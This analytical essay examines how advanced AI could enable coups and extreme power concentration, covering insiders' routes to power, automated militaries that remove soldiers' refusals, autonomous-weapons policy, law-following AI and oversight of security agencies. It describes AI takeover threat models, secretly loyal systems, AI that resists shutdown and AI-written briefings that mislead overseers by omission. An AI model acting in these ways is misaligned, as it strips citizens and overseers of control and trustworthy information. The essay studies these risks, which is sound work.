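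People could lose control of their government without a coup or any obvious backsliding. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice and research organisation, Hadshar describes an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most money wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. Nobody in this scenario seizes power on a particular day, so a general or a judge would have no clear moment to refuse to cooperate.

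### What each insider has and lacks

The people best placed to attempt a seizure of power start from very different positions.

| Insider | Already has | Still lacks | Most plausible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Legal authority over the armed forces, public legitimacy and political supporters | Direct control of the AI models, and a way past courts, legislators and reluctant officials | Openly demanding obedient AI, then backsliding or a self-coup |
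| Project leader | The models, the computing power and the best knowledge of what the models can do | Soldiers, legal authority and public legitimacy | Secret loyalty in systems that the state buys |
| Senior officer | Command of troops, security clearance and the ear of other commanders | Control of the models and any mandate to govern | A conventional coup with help from AI |

A head of government would need the least help to seize power. Much of what he would ask for, such as robots that obey the commander-in-chief, would sound like an ordinary use of his powers, and he could say that a foreign threat left no time for debate. He would still need people who know how to build the systems, which is one reason for him to ally with an AI company.

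Project leaders planning a coup would have little precedent to follow. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over its own country, though American companies did sometimes arrange coups in poor countries, most famously in the "banana republics" dominated by fruit exporters. Manufacturers needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and the soldiers were loyal to the state. Governments also bought from many suppliers, who would all have had to join the plot. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could act without other suppliers.

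Full automation might make it harder for senior officers to stage a coup. In Singh's account, a general has an advantage because other officers know him and come when he calls. If robots replaced those officers and their troops, his personal influence would matter less than whose orders the robots followed. He would be most dangerous in a partly automated army, where he still had human followers and could also use advanced hacking tools.

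### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user nonplus that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was only an even chance that both assumptions hold would put this danger at about 12%.

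More than half of that 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. Of these, nonplus thinks the two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to about 8%. A company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

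The 23% differs from the chance of a coup in the United States because it includes a victory by a foreign autocracy, which would require no coup, and leaves out a coup whose leaders never gained power beyond one country. Control by fewer than 25 people would be an enormous change from the present. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

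The figure is a judgement. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's beliefs consistent, but it cannot test them. Past coups do not help much either, because none used the kind of AI that Forethought describes.

Davidson told AXRP that he would rank AI-enabled coups second in importance among the risks from advanced AI, after a takeover by AI itself. He thinks extra effort is more valuable on coups because fewer people work on them. He ranks coups above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because very few people want to kill everyone, whereas many people want power and some of them will control the best AI. He admits that he has not studied this comparison in depth.

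### Reasons for doubt

Someone who stages a coup with AI might end up handing power to the AI. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the chance of an AI takeover is something like a coin flip if we build AI as fast and as easily as we can. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes Patel, the podcast's host, as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. These numbers cannot simply be added to nonplus's 23%, which assumes that the AI obeys.

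Davidson replies that the objection matters only if the plotter knows about the problem. A president who knew that his robots were unreliable would not want to trust them with a coup. If he wrongly thought they were loyal, he could still use them to overthrow the constitution, and they could then overthrow him. Citizens would lose their political order whether or not the robots turned on him. Progress in making AI obedient could therefore increase the danger of a coup if it gave plotters more confidence, even though it would reduce the danger of an AI takeover.

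The rarity of coups in rich democracies is better evidence against the whole idea. The United States has never had a successful military coup, and Davidson himself says that US military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law. He answers that this record depends on human soldiers, so it is weak evidence about an army that no longer needs them. That is fair, but soldiers' loyalty is probably not the only reason coups are rare. People in rich democracies also have more to lose from a coup, and most of them regard elections as the only legitimate way to take power. A plotter with loyal robots would still have to govern those people, at least until machines could do their work.

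History is less reassuring about elected leaders. Venezuela and Hungary both had elections and functioning courts when their leaders began to weaken the checks on their power, and many commentators believe that something similar is happening in the United States. This suggests that an American insider who seizes power is more likely to be a president who gradually weakens those checks than a general who stages a military coup.

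Rivals with similar AI could also stop a plot. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capabilities. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that activists can also use AI to organise and to expose corruption that autocrats would once have found easier to hide.

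Davidson and his colleagues accept that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same AI. But they expect companies to keep their best systems internal for months before release, and once AI speeds up its own development, a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Access to similar models also wouldn't give everyone similar power, since an activist with an excellent chatbot cannot stop a drone and a rival company has no legal right to field an army. Competition between companies is therefore a better defence against a chief executive, whom the government could stop with a competitor's help, than against a president, who already commands the armed forces and can give the competitors orders too.

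## Soldiers who refuse orders, and armed forces that could not

The refusal check is the limit on rulers that comes from needing soldiers, police and officials who may disobey. Constitutions rarely mention it, but military law recognises a small part of it. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

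### Ways of refusing

Open refusal is the riskiest way to disobey, because armies punish it severely. Shirking is safer, because nobody can prove that a driver who takes a wrong turn or a colonel who asks for the order in writing meant to disobey. A soldier who defects takes his weapon to the other side. In February 1986 the Philippine defence minister and a senior general renounced President Ferdinand Marcos and shut themselves in a military camp with a few hundred men. Crowds surrounded the camp to protect them, and Marcos fled the country three days later.

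Civilian officials can also refuse orders. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. He gave up after four days.

Rulers' fear of disobedience is itself a check on them. A president who expects his generals to refuse an order, or to tell a newspaper about it, may never give it. In stable democracies this fear probably restrains rulers more than actual refusals do, but nobody can measure its effect because orders that were never given leave no record.

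### When armies refuse

In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), the political scientist Zoltan Barany compared how armies responded to uprisings from Iran in 1979 to the Arab revolts of 2011. In 2011 the armies of Tunisia and Egypt abandoned their presidents, those of Libya and Yemen split, and those of Syria and Bahrain largely stood by their rulers. Barany thinks an army's response depends on a combination of conditions, including how united it is, whether it relies on conscripts, how well the regime has treated it, and whether its generals regard the regime as legitimate.

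Conscripts are unreliable against a crowd because they come from the same families and streets as the protesters. Bahrain's rulers, who belong to the country's Sunni minority, avoided this problem long before robot soldiers were available. They filled the security forces mainly with Sunnis, many of them from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that nonviolence helps partly because soldiers are more willing to defect to protesters who aren't shooting at them. In a 2008 article, they estimated that defections by the security forces made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

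That number comes from a statistical model and cannot be a simple ratio of success rates, because more than half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Soldiers also desert governments that are already losing, so some of the defections were a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it. Even so, it is hard to find a case in which unarmed people brought down a government whose forces were all willing to keep shooting.

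The check may already be weakening. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the previous decade, and suggested that governments had become better at dividing and outlasting protesters.

### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. One battalion's tanks changed sides. The KGB's elite Alpha unit was supposed to storm the building on the second night, but its officers decided that this would be a massacre and refused. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next morning.

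Two years later Yeltsin was president of an independent Russia and in conflict with its parliament. His defence minister hesitated for hours and wanted a written order, but tanks eventually shelled the building that soldiers had refused to attack in 1991.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. An officer who controlled Seoul's airspace held up their helicopters for more than half an hour because he did not know what the flight was for. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not pass the instruction on. Many of the soldiers moved slowly once they arrived. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him in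 April 2025, it said the assembly had been able to vote so quickly partly because soldiers and police had carried out their duties passively.

Hardly anyone in Seoul openly refused orders. Several commanders sent their men, and some of those men smashed windows to get in. If the troops had arrived half an hour earlier, or the lawmakers half an hour later, the soldiers' slowness might not have been enough.

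In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the students occupying Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a court-martial later sent him to prison for five years. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city, so the Communist Party leadership spent two weeks assembling about 200,000 soldiers from many different units. On the night of 3 June, the troops shot their way in and killed hundreds of people at least. Xu's army took part under other officers.

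The refusals differed more in how much time the rulers had and how many other units they could call on than in the courage of those who refused. Refusal by a few people works best when rulers have little time. The Soviet plotters had one specialist unit ready to storm a building and lost their nerve when it refused. The Chinese leadership could wait until it had enough units that would obey.

### What automation would remove

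If the force sent to the assembly in Seoul had consisted entirely of machines that obeyed the president, nobody at the door would have had to choose whether to lay hands on a lawmaker. There would have been no officers between the president and the door to delay his orders or fail to pass them on. Nobody would have testified afterwards about what Yoon had said, except perhaps whoever was in the room with him. The president would also not have had to guess whether his forces would follow him, an uncertainty that may have deterred earlier presidents from trying the same thing.

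Even partial automation of the armed forces can remove much of the check that soldiers provide by refusing orders. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

A ruler with a fully automated force would still need maintainers to charge batteries and replace broken parts, and they could walk out. But the fleet could keep working for days or weeks without them, longer than the six hours that Yoon's attempt to impose martial law lasted.

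Suppliers could withhold software updates or cut off access to a model that runs on their own computers, and cutting off access might take effect at once. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a good military reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise disable those systems during a war, but the rule would also stop a supplier from disabling them during a coup.

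Programmers can refuse only while they are building the system, when they often cannot tell what someone will use it for. If launching a fleet takes codes from several officers, as launching nuclear missiles from an American silo takes two officers, any one of them can block the launch when the order comes. But a ruler who depends on ten people can choose all ten himself, which he could never do with a hundred thousand soldiers.

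### How automated armed forces are

Machines already do much of the killing in some wars, but people still operate most of them, and even a drone pilot miles from the front can refuse to fly. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said in November that the technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

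AI may take over military staff work before it replaces pilots. The US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. Analysts and planners used to do this work by hand, and they are among the first to see when a target list contains something it should not.

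On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Led by a four-star officer, it would buy drones and robots and bring them into every part of the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by January 7 and want the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

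For now the command "remains a concept", according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a guide for contractors. The guide also describes the Army's plans to field autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and supply boats by the 2028 fiscal year, along with systems that work alongside soldiers. The plans also call for more soldiers who specialise in robotics. They fall far short of an army without people, and the United States will probably depend on a very large number of soldiers for years, but the danger is that a race would shorten that period.

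### What American policy requires

The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither this directive nor its original version requires a human to approve every shot, though many people think that is what the phrase means. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects a colonel who made that mistake in 2021 about the original version.

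Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision of these rules imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

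The directive is meant to prevent accidents, which it calls "unintended engagements". If a commander illegally orders a drone swarm to surround the Capitol and the swarm obeys, the engagement is intended. The commander has also exercised human judgement, though only one person's, and the directive sets no minimum number of people who must agree. It requires that a system can be switched off in case of "unintended behavior", but the person with the switch may be the one who gave the order. The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense, so it would not cover police robots under another department.

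NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on the Washington Post's reporting, reports that officials were still revising it in late September, about three weeks after that deadline. The president's instructions for the new version require AI systems to operate in accordance with the law. The systems must also be "steerable, and controllable" and respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as serving "a lawful objective". The memorandum does not explain what a system should do if the chain of command gives it an unlawful order.

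A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would require that operators be able to shut down systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", which is broader than the directive's wording. In the summer, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Both measures would help preserve the human check that soldiers provide by refusing orders. An operator who can shut down a system would be in much the same position as a soldier who can refuse, and the records could replace some of the testimony that automation would remove.

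International rules will probably not fill the gap soon. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a requirement that humans verify targets from a draft UN text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. In November, members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed only to "elaborate" rules by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. Even a strong treaty under that convention would do little against a coup, because the convention covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

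### Machines that follow the law

Perhaps AI agents could refuse illegal orders themselves, as Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose in *Law-Following AI*, published in the Fordham Law Review in 2025. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. They want developers to build agents that reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the paper, explains that the proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee cannot excuse a crime by saying that his boss ordered it, and O'Keefe and his co-authors see no reason to build machines without that limit.

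Law-following machines are an attractive idea for armies, but the cases of Seoul, Moscow and Beijing show how hard it would be to apply. Yoon's order to drag out lawmakers is the easiest case. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law and lets a majority of the assembly end it, so using soldiers to prevent that vote was plainly illegal. In Moscow the plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice president had taken over, as the Soviet constitution allowed if a president could not serve. A law-following machine would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was really ill. In Beijing the government had the constitutional power to impose martial law on parts of the city. Xu broke the law by refusing his order, and a law-following machine might have obeyed it.

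Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a valuable check partly because people sometimes refuse lawful orders they find monstrous. An army of machines that followed the law would also offer little protection against democratic backsliding, because if a leader's majority in the legislature changed the law, the machines would follow the new law.

Whether an order is legal often depends on its purpose. A robot that carries a lawmaker out of a burning building does much the same thing as one that carries her out to stop a vote. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that many laws depend on human notions such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI systems. A plotter could also hide the purpose by giving each machine a harmless task, such as closing one road. Forethought adds that military leaders could have their own AI write justifications to persuade the military's systems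 to support a coup.

Somebody also has to decide quickly whether an order is legal. Courts are the natural authority, but they are slow. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him in June, which was unusually fast. The lawmakers in Seoul had two and a half hours to vote against martial law. Government lawyers could answer sooner, but they work for the president. The remaining option is for the machine to interpret the law itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law", but the law a machine embodies depends on whoever trained it.

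Mistaken refusals would be common too. Suppose an army's systems receive a million orders, ten of which belong to a coup. If the systems refuse nine of those ten, but also one in every thousand lawful orders, they will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders, and more than 99% of their refusals will be errors. Officers would learn to treat a refusal as a malfunction, and in wartime a wrong refusal could get people killed.

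Giving military robots a short list of forbidden acts would reduce errors. Designers might, for instance, bar them from ever entering the legislature. But on January 6, 2021, National Guard soldiers went to the US Capitol to help clear it of rioters who were trying to stop Congress from certifying an election. A robot with that rule would have stayed outside. A better list would need exceptions, and someone plotting a coup would claim that one of them applied.

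### Kemalist AI

In an October 2026 essay, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, shares the worry that AI could free would-be tyrants from needing workers and soldiers, most of whom believe in democracy. He does not think that dividing control would solve the problem. If every order to the military AI needed the agreement of the president, the Speaker of the House and the country's top officers, those few could rule together as an oligarchy. Each order could instead require 51% of voters to sign it with a private digital key, but Alexander doubts anyone would implement this.

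Alexander concludes that AI soldiers would have to be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He calls this "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish officers who considered themselves guardians of the secular republic founded by Kemal Atatürk. He accepts that this is a kind of handover, because the government would ultimately rest on machines that believe in democracy. He thinks it is not very different from relying on human soldiers who believe in democracy, "just more final".

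His case against dividing control is weaker than he suggests. Three rivals who must all agree to a coup are much safer than one president who can decide alone, and most constitutional checks work by making plotters find more accomplices. Dividing control may be a poor replacement for a million soldiers who could refuse orders, but it is better than nothing, and it does not require anyone to define democracy for a machine.

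The Turkish officers are also a worrying model. They overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced out two more in 1971 and 1997. After the first coup they hanged the prime minister. Each time they said they had acted to save the republic, and they handed power back to civilians. An AI with the same role would also have to decide when an elected leader has become a threat. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, it might have to choose a president.

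It would also be harder to correct. An army's outlook slowly changes as old officers retire and young ones join from a changing society. Machines would keep the idea of democracy their designers built into them unless somebody could alter it, and anyone who could alter it could also remove it. Alexander himself describes how the arrangement could grow, since people who trusted the military's AI more than their politicians would be tempted to let AI govern directly. His essay goes on to consider an AI president.

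### Safeguard or loss of control

Control by a state differs from control by its president when the president acts against the state. People don't say that South Korea lost control of its army when a general did not pass on an order. An AI that disobeys a president who is acting against the state is, strictly speaking, out of the president's control, but it may still be under the state's.

What a machine does after it refuses matters more. Xu refused to lead his army into Beijing, then let his superiors replace and imprison him, whereas the Turkish officers put tanks on the streets. An AI that declines an illegal order, reports it to a court or legislature and lets people shut it down leaves humans in charge. If it arrested the president, or resisted shutdown because it expected its replacement to obey, citizens would depend on its judgement just as they now fear depending on a president's.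 A mistake by the first kind of machine would lose the state one operation, perhaps an important one, while a mistake by the second kind could end the state's constitutional order.

A ruler can replace machines that only decline orders, just as the Chinese leadership replaced soldiers who refused in 1989. Sometimes this would be harder with machines than with soldiers. Suppose that a ruler needs just one of ten units to obey and that each has an even chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. If they all run the same AI, they will probably all give the same answer, and the chance rises to about one in two. Real soldiers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a ruler can still look for a unit from another province or an officer who wants a promotion, which he could not do with identical machines.

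A president whose military AI refused an order would try to change the AI, and all the identical machines would then become obedient at once. He might install an older version that lacked the restriction or order engineers to retrain the current one. The memorandum of June 2026 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and a president could describe removing a refusal as corrective action. How well a refusal protects the constitution therefore depends on how long it takes to undo and how many people have to agree. If one official can undo it overnight, it protects the constitution only about as well as that official's own willingness to refuse.

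## Civilian control of the security agencies

Soldiers rarely receive an order as plainly illegal as Yoon's. In ordinary times a democracy depends on civilian control, the ability of lawful civilian authorities to direct and discipline the military and intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies are especially hard to control because they work in secret, and their overseers learn about much of that work only from the agencies themselves.

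### Escape and capture

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described two ways to control an army. Under "objective" control, civilians let officers run military affairs as a profession, and in return the officers stay out of politics. Under "subjective" control, one civilian group, such as a ruling party, makes the officers share its interests and outlook. Huntington preferred objective control, but it suits a tank division better than a domestic intelligence service, because deciding which citizens to watch is a political act.

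Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows the principal-agent model that economists use for employers and employees. Civilians (the principal) delegate a job to officers (the agent) who know more about it than they do. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians would want if they knew what the officers know, and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences instead, for example by exaggerating the cost of an operation they dislike. Civilians can tell the difference only by monitoring, which takes time and money and can interfere with the job.

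Suppose an agency would gain 2 by ignoring a rule and lose 10 if its overseers found out. It will obey as long as it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. If it runs 100 operations a month and the overseers have time to examine 30 of them, that chance is 30%, so the agency obeys.

Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, meaning that officers should carry out a lawful policy even if they think it foolish. This is good advice for a general who disagrees with the president about a war, but it doesn't help if the president wants to use the general against Congress.

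Civilian control can therefore fail in two opposite ways. An agency can escape its elected leaders by hiding what it does, or by becoming too useful or too feared to discipline. Or an elected leader can capture an agency and use it against his opponents. A captured agency may look perfectly controlled because it does what the president wants, but it is also supposed to serve Congress, which writes its laws and funds it, and the voters, who elect both the president and Congress.

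Security agencies that are independent enough to resist a leader's illegal orders can also escape civilian control. In July 1970 President Richard Nixon approved a plan, drafted by his aide Tom Charles Huston, to let the agencies open mail, break into homes and expand wiretapping. He withdrew his approval within days because J. Edgar Hoover objected. Hoover had run the FBI since 1924, and presidents were afraid to dismiss him. His independence made him a menace to many Americans, but it also let him block the illegal plan. He seems to have worried more about exposure than about the law.

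The CIA had been opening mail since 1953. It did not tell Nixon this when the agencies asked for his permission to open mail, and it continued after he withdrew his permission.

Civilian control can fail if a president captures the security agencies for his own ends or if the agencies escape control altogether. *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (Ingber, 2018) describes how modern writers tend to see only one of these dangers. Some regard the security bureaucracy as a "deep state" that answers to nobody, so they distrust any resistance to the president. Others regard it as a benevolent check on an imperial president. People who hold the first view will want more political appointees and easier dismissals, which would make the agencies easier to capture. People who hold the second will want officials to have secure jobs and independence, which would make it easier for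 the agencies to escape control.

The two failures can also make each other worse. Early in Donald Trump's first term, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that anonymous resistance by officials supported his story of an unaccountable elite. It said he responded by trusting officials less and politicising the machinery of government. In January 2025, at the start of his second term, he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments. This removed people who might have reported his own abuses, though supporters could describe it as an elected president taking charge of the bureaucracy.

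### What the Church Committee found

The best evidence of both failures comes from a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the FBI had carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, yet the government had prosecuted no one since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow. Under a programme called COINTELPRO, the FBI also tried to disrupt political groups by sending anonymous letters to break up marriages and by getting people fired. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King Jr. secret recordings of his private life, with a note that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

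The CIA's founding law barred it from internal security work, but between 1953 and 1973 it opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters in the United States and indexed almost 1.5 million names from them. Another CIA operation, which looked for foreign influence on the protest movements of the 1960s, indexed about 300,000 people. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies over some thirty years. Towards the end of that period, its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 a month.

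Elected leaders often had not known about these programmes, or had not asked. But the committee also found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had accepted political intelligence from the agencies it was supposed to control. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. Nixon received political gossip from wiretaps that he had justified as a search for leaks.

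Nearly 250,000 letters in twenty years is about 34 a day, which looks modest by modern standards. The number was limited because somebody had to open, photograph and reseal each letter. A language model could read that many in minutes. Church said in August 1975 that if a tyrant ever took power and turned the NSA's technology on Americans, there would be "no place to hide".

The committee could investigate partly because people had already exposed some of the abuses. In 1970 a former Army captain, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the Army was spying on civilians. In 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974, a month before the Senate created the committee.

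The reforms that followed gave the courts and Congress a role in intelligence work that presidents and agencies had kept to themselves. Each house of Congress set up a permanent intelligence committee, and a 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get warrants from a special court, which meets in secret, for most wiretaps aimed at foreign spies in the United States. President Gerald Ford banned political assassination after the Church Committee found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro.

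Congress also limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term, which prevents another tenure as long as Hoover's and lets a director outlast the president who appointed him. A president can still dismiss a director, as Bill Clinton did in 1993 and Trump did in 2017.

### Do elected officials only ratify?

Michael Glennon's *National Security and Double Government* (2014) argues that none of this restored control. Glennon, a law professor who once advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asks why Barack Obama continued most of the national security policies he had criticised as a candidate. His answer draws on Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1867 that Britain had "dignified" institutions, such as the monarchy, that impressed the public, and "efficient" ones, such as the cabinet, that governed. Glennon thinks the presidency, Congress and the courts have become America's dignified institutions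 in matters of security, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the decisions. He calls these officials the Trumanites because President Truman created much of the system they run.

Glennon says there is no conspiracy and that everyone is responding to incentives. Members of Congress must deal with every subject, so they defer to specialists. They also fear being blamed if they vote to restrain the agencies and an attack follows, whereas voting to support the agencies is rarely politically risky. Courts dismiss challenges to secret programmes because the plaintiffs cannot prove that the programmes affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because it found the plaintiffs' fears too speculative. Glennon says surveillance of the kind they feared was going on at the time.

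Michael Glennon thinks security officials would usually obey a president's order to reverse policy, but that the president would almost never give one. The officials control the information, draft the options and often write the orders that the president signs. In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom only 247 were political appointees. A president who overruled the experts and turned out to be wrong would also take all the blame.

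The law scholar Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, had argued the opposite in 2012. He wrote that at least some members of the intelligence committees know about everything significant that happens in American intelligence, and that the system's main virtue is its ability to correct itself. Glennon replies that outsiders have no way to know this, and that his own years in the Senate suggested otherwise. The *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls his theory only partly correct because the president also has ample power. It points out that the White House led recent changes in policy towards Iran, Israel and Cuba.

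Glennon has an answer to such examples, but it weakens his theory. He says the system needs some exceptions so that the public keeps believing in elections. If agreement between presidents and agencies shows that the agencies rule, and disagreement only hides their rule, no evidence could count against the theory. Continuity also has simpler explanations. Obama may have changed his mind when he read the intelligence, and a legislator who supports the agencies because voters would punish a lapse in security is responding to voters.

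The agencies are also less united than the phrase "deep state" suggests. The Carnegie Endowment calls a unitary deep state a fiction, and in *The “Deep State” Myth and the Real Executive Branch Bureaucracy* (2017) Ingber calls the story of an organised network of all-powerful bureaucrats "pernicious". This objection only partly applies to Glennon. He also rejects the idea of a conspiracy, but he says that presidents lose mainly when the officials are "unified". It is unclear how often that happens. *Deconstructing the Deep State* (2018) says that scholars of foreign policy have largely neglected the influence of lower-level officials.

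The events of 2013 to 2015 support both sides. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. An official oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Elected officials did restrain the agency, as Goldsmith would expect, but only after Snowden had broken the law to tell the public. By then the programme had continued through a change of president.

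Glennon's claim is therefore most convincing for programmes the public does not know about. It is much less convincing when a president is determined to change an agency and willing to fire people, as Trump has been since 2025. An AGI programme run in a race would probably be secret, so the claim would fit it well unless the president took a personal interest.

### How AGI could widen the gap

AGI would first make it harder for overseers to understand what they oversee. Few of them would have clearance, as with the Manhattan Project, and clearance alone does not help much. Glennon reports that members of Congress who wanted to read about the NSA's phone records programme had to go to a secure room without their own staff, and could not take notes out. A lawmaker with a legal background could at least judge a legal memo's argument by reading it there, but reading a description of an AI model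 does not show how the model behaves.

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised the Biden White House on national security law, describes two obstacles to overseeing security agencies that use AI. Secrecy already hides security decisions from the public, and the workings of AI systems are obscure even to the people who use them. An outsider who gets past the secrecy may still not learn why a system flagged one person and ignored another.

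Overseers may also be unable to get a comparable system to test, since companies may keep their best models internal. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues think companies may never release some of them (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). Partly to stop a company from building up power unnoticed, they recommend strict rules on which employees can use the best systems, two internal oversight bodies, and disclosure of the systems' abilities to selected government agencies.

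These protections against a company are sensible, but disclosure to a security agency would do little to restrain the agency, which would then know more than Congress. Stix and colleagues do not examine what would happen if companies merged with a government project, though they note that many of the concerns would remain.

Overseers depend on briefings, which an agency could have its AI prepare. If the agency asked for the most persuasive accurate account of a programme, an AI that knew each senator's record and worries could, without lying, leave out whatever would trouble that senator. Glennon cites reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had "blatantly misled" President George W. Bush and others about whether its harsh interrogations worked. The committee's staff had to go through more than six million pages of CIA records to reach their conclusions. Many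 were messages between officers, some of whom had objected to what they saw.

If AI systems did the security agencies' work, there would be fewer officers to object or alert the public. Pyle and Snowden could expose programmes because the agencies needed people like them to run those programmes.

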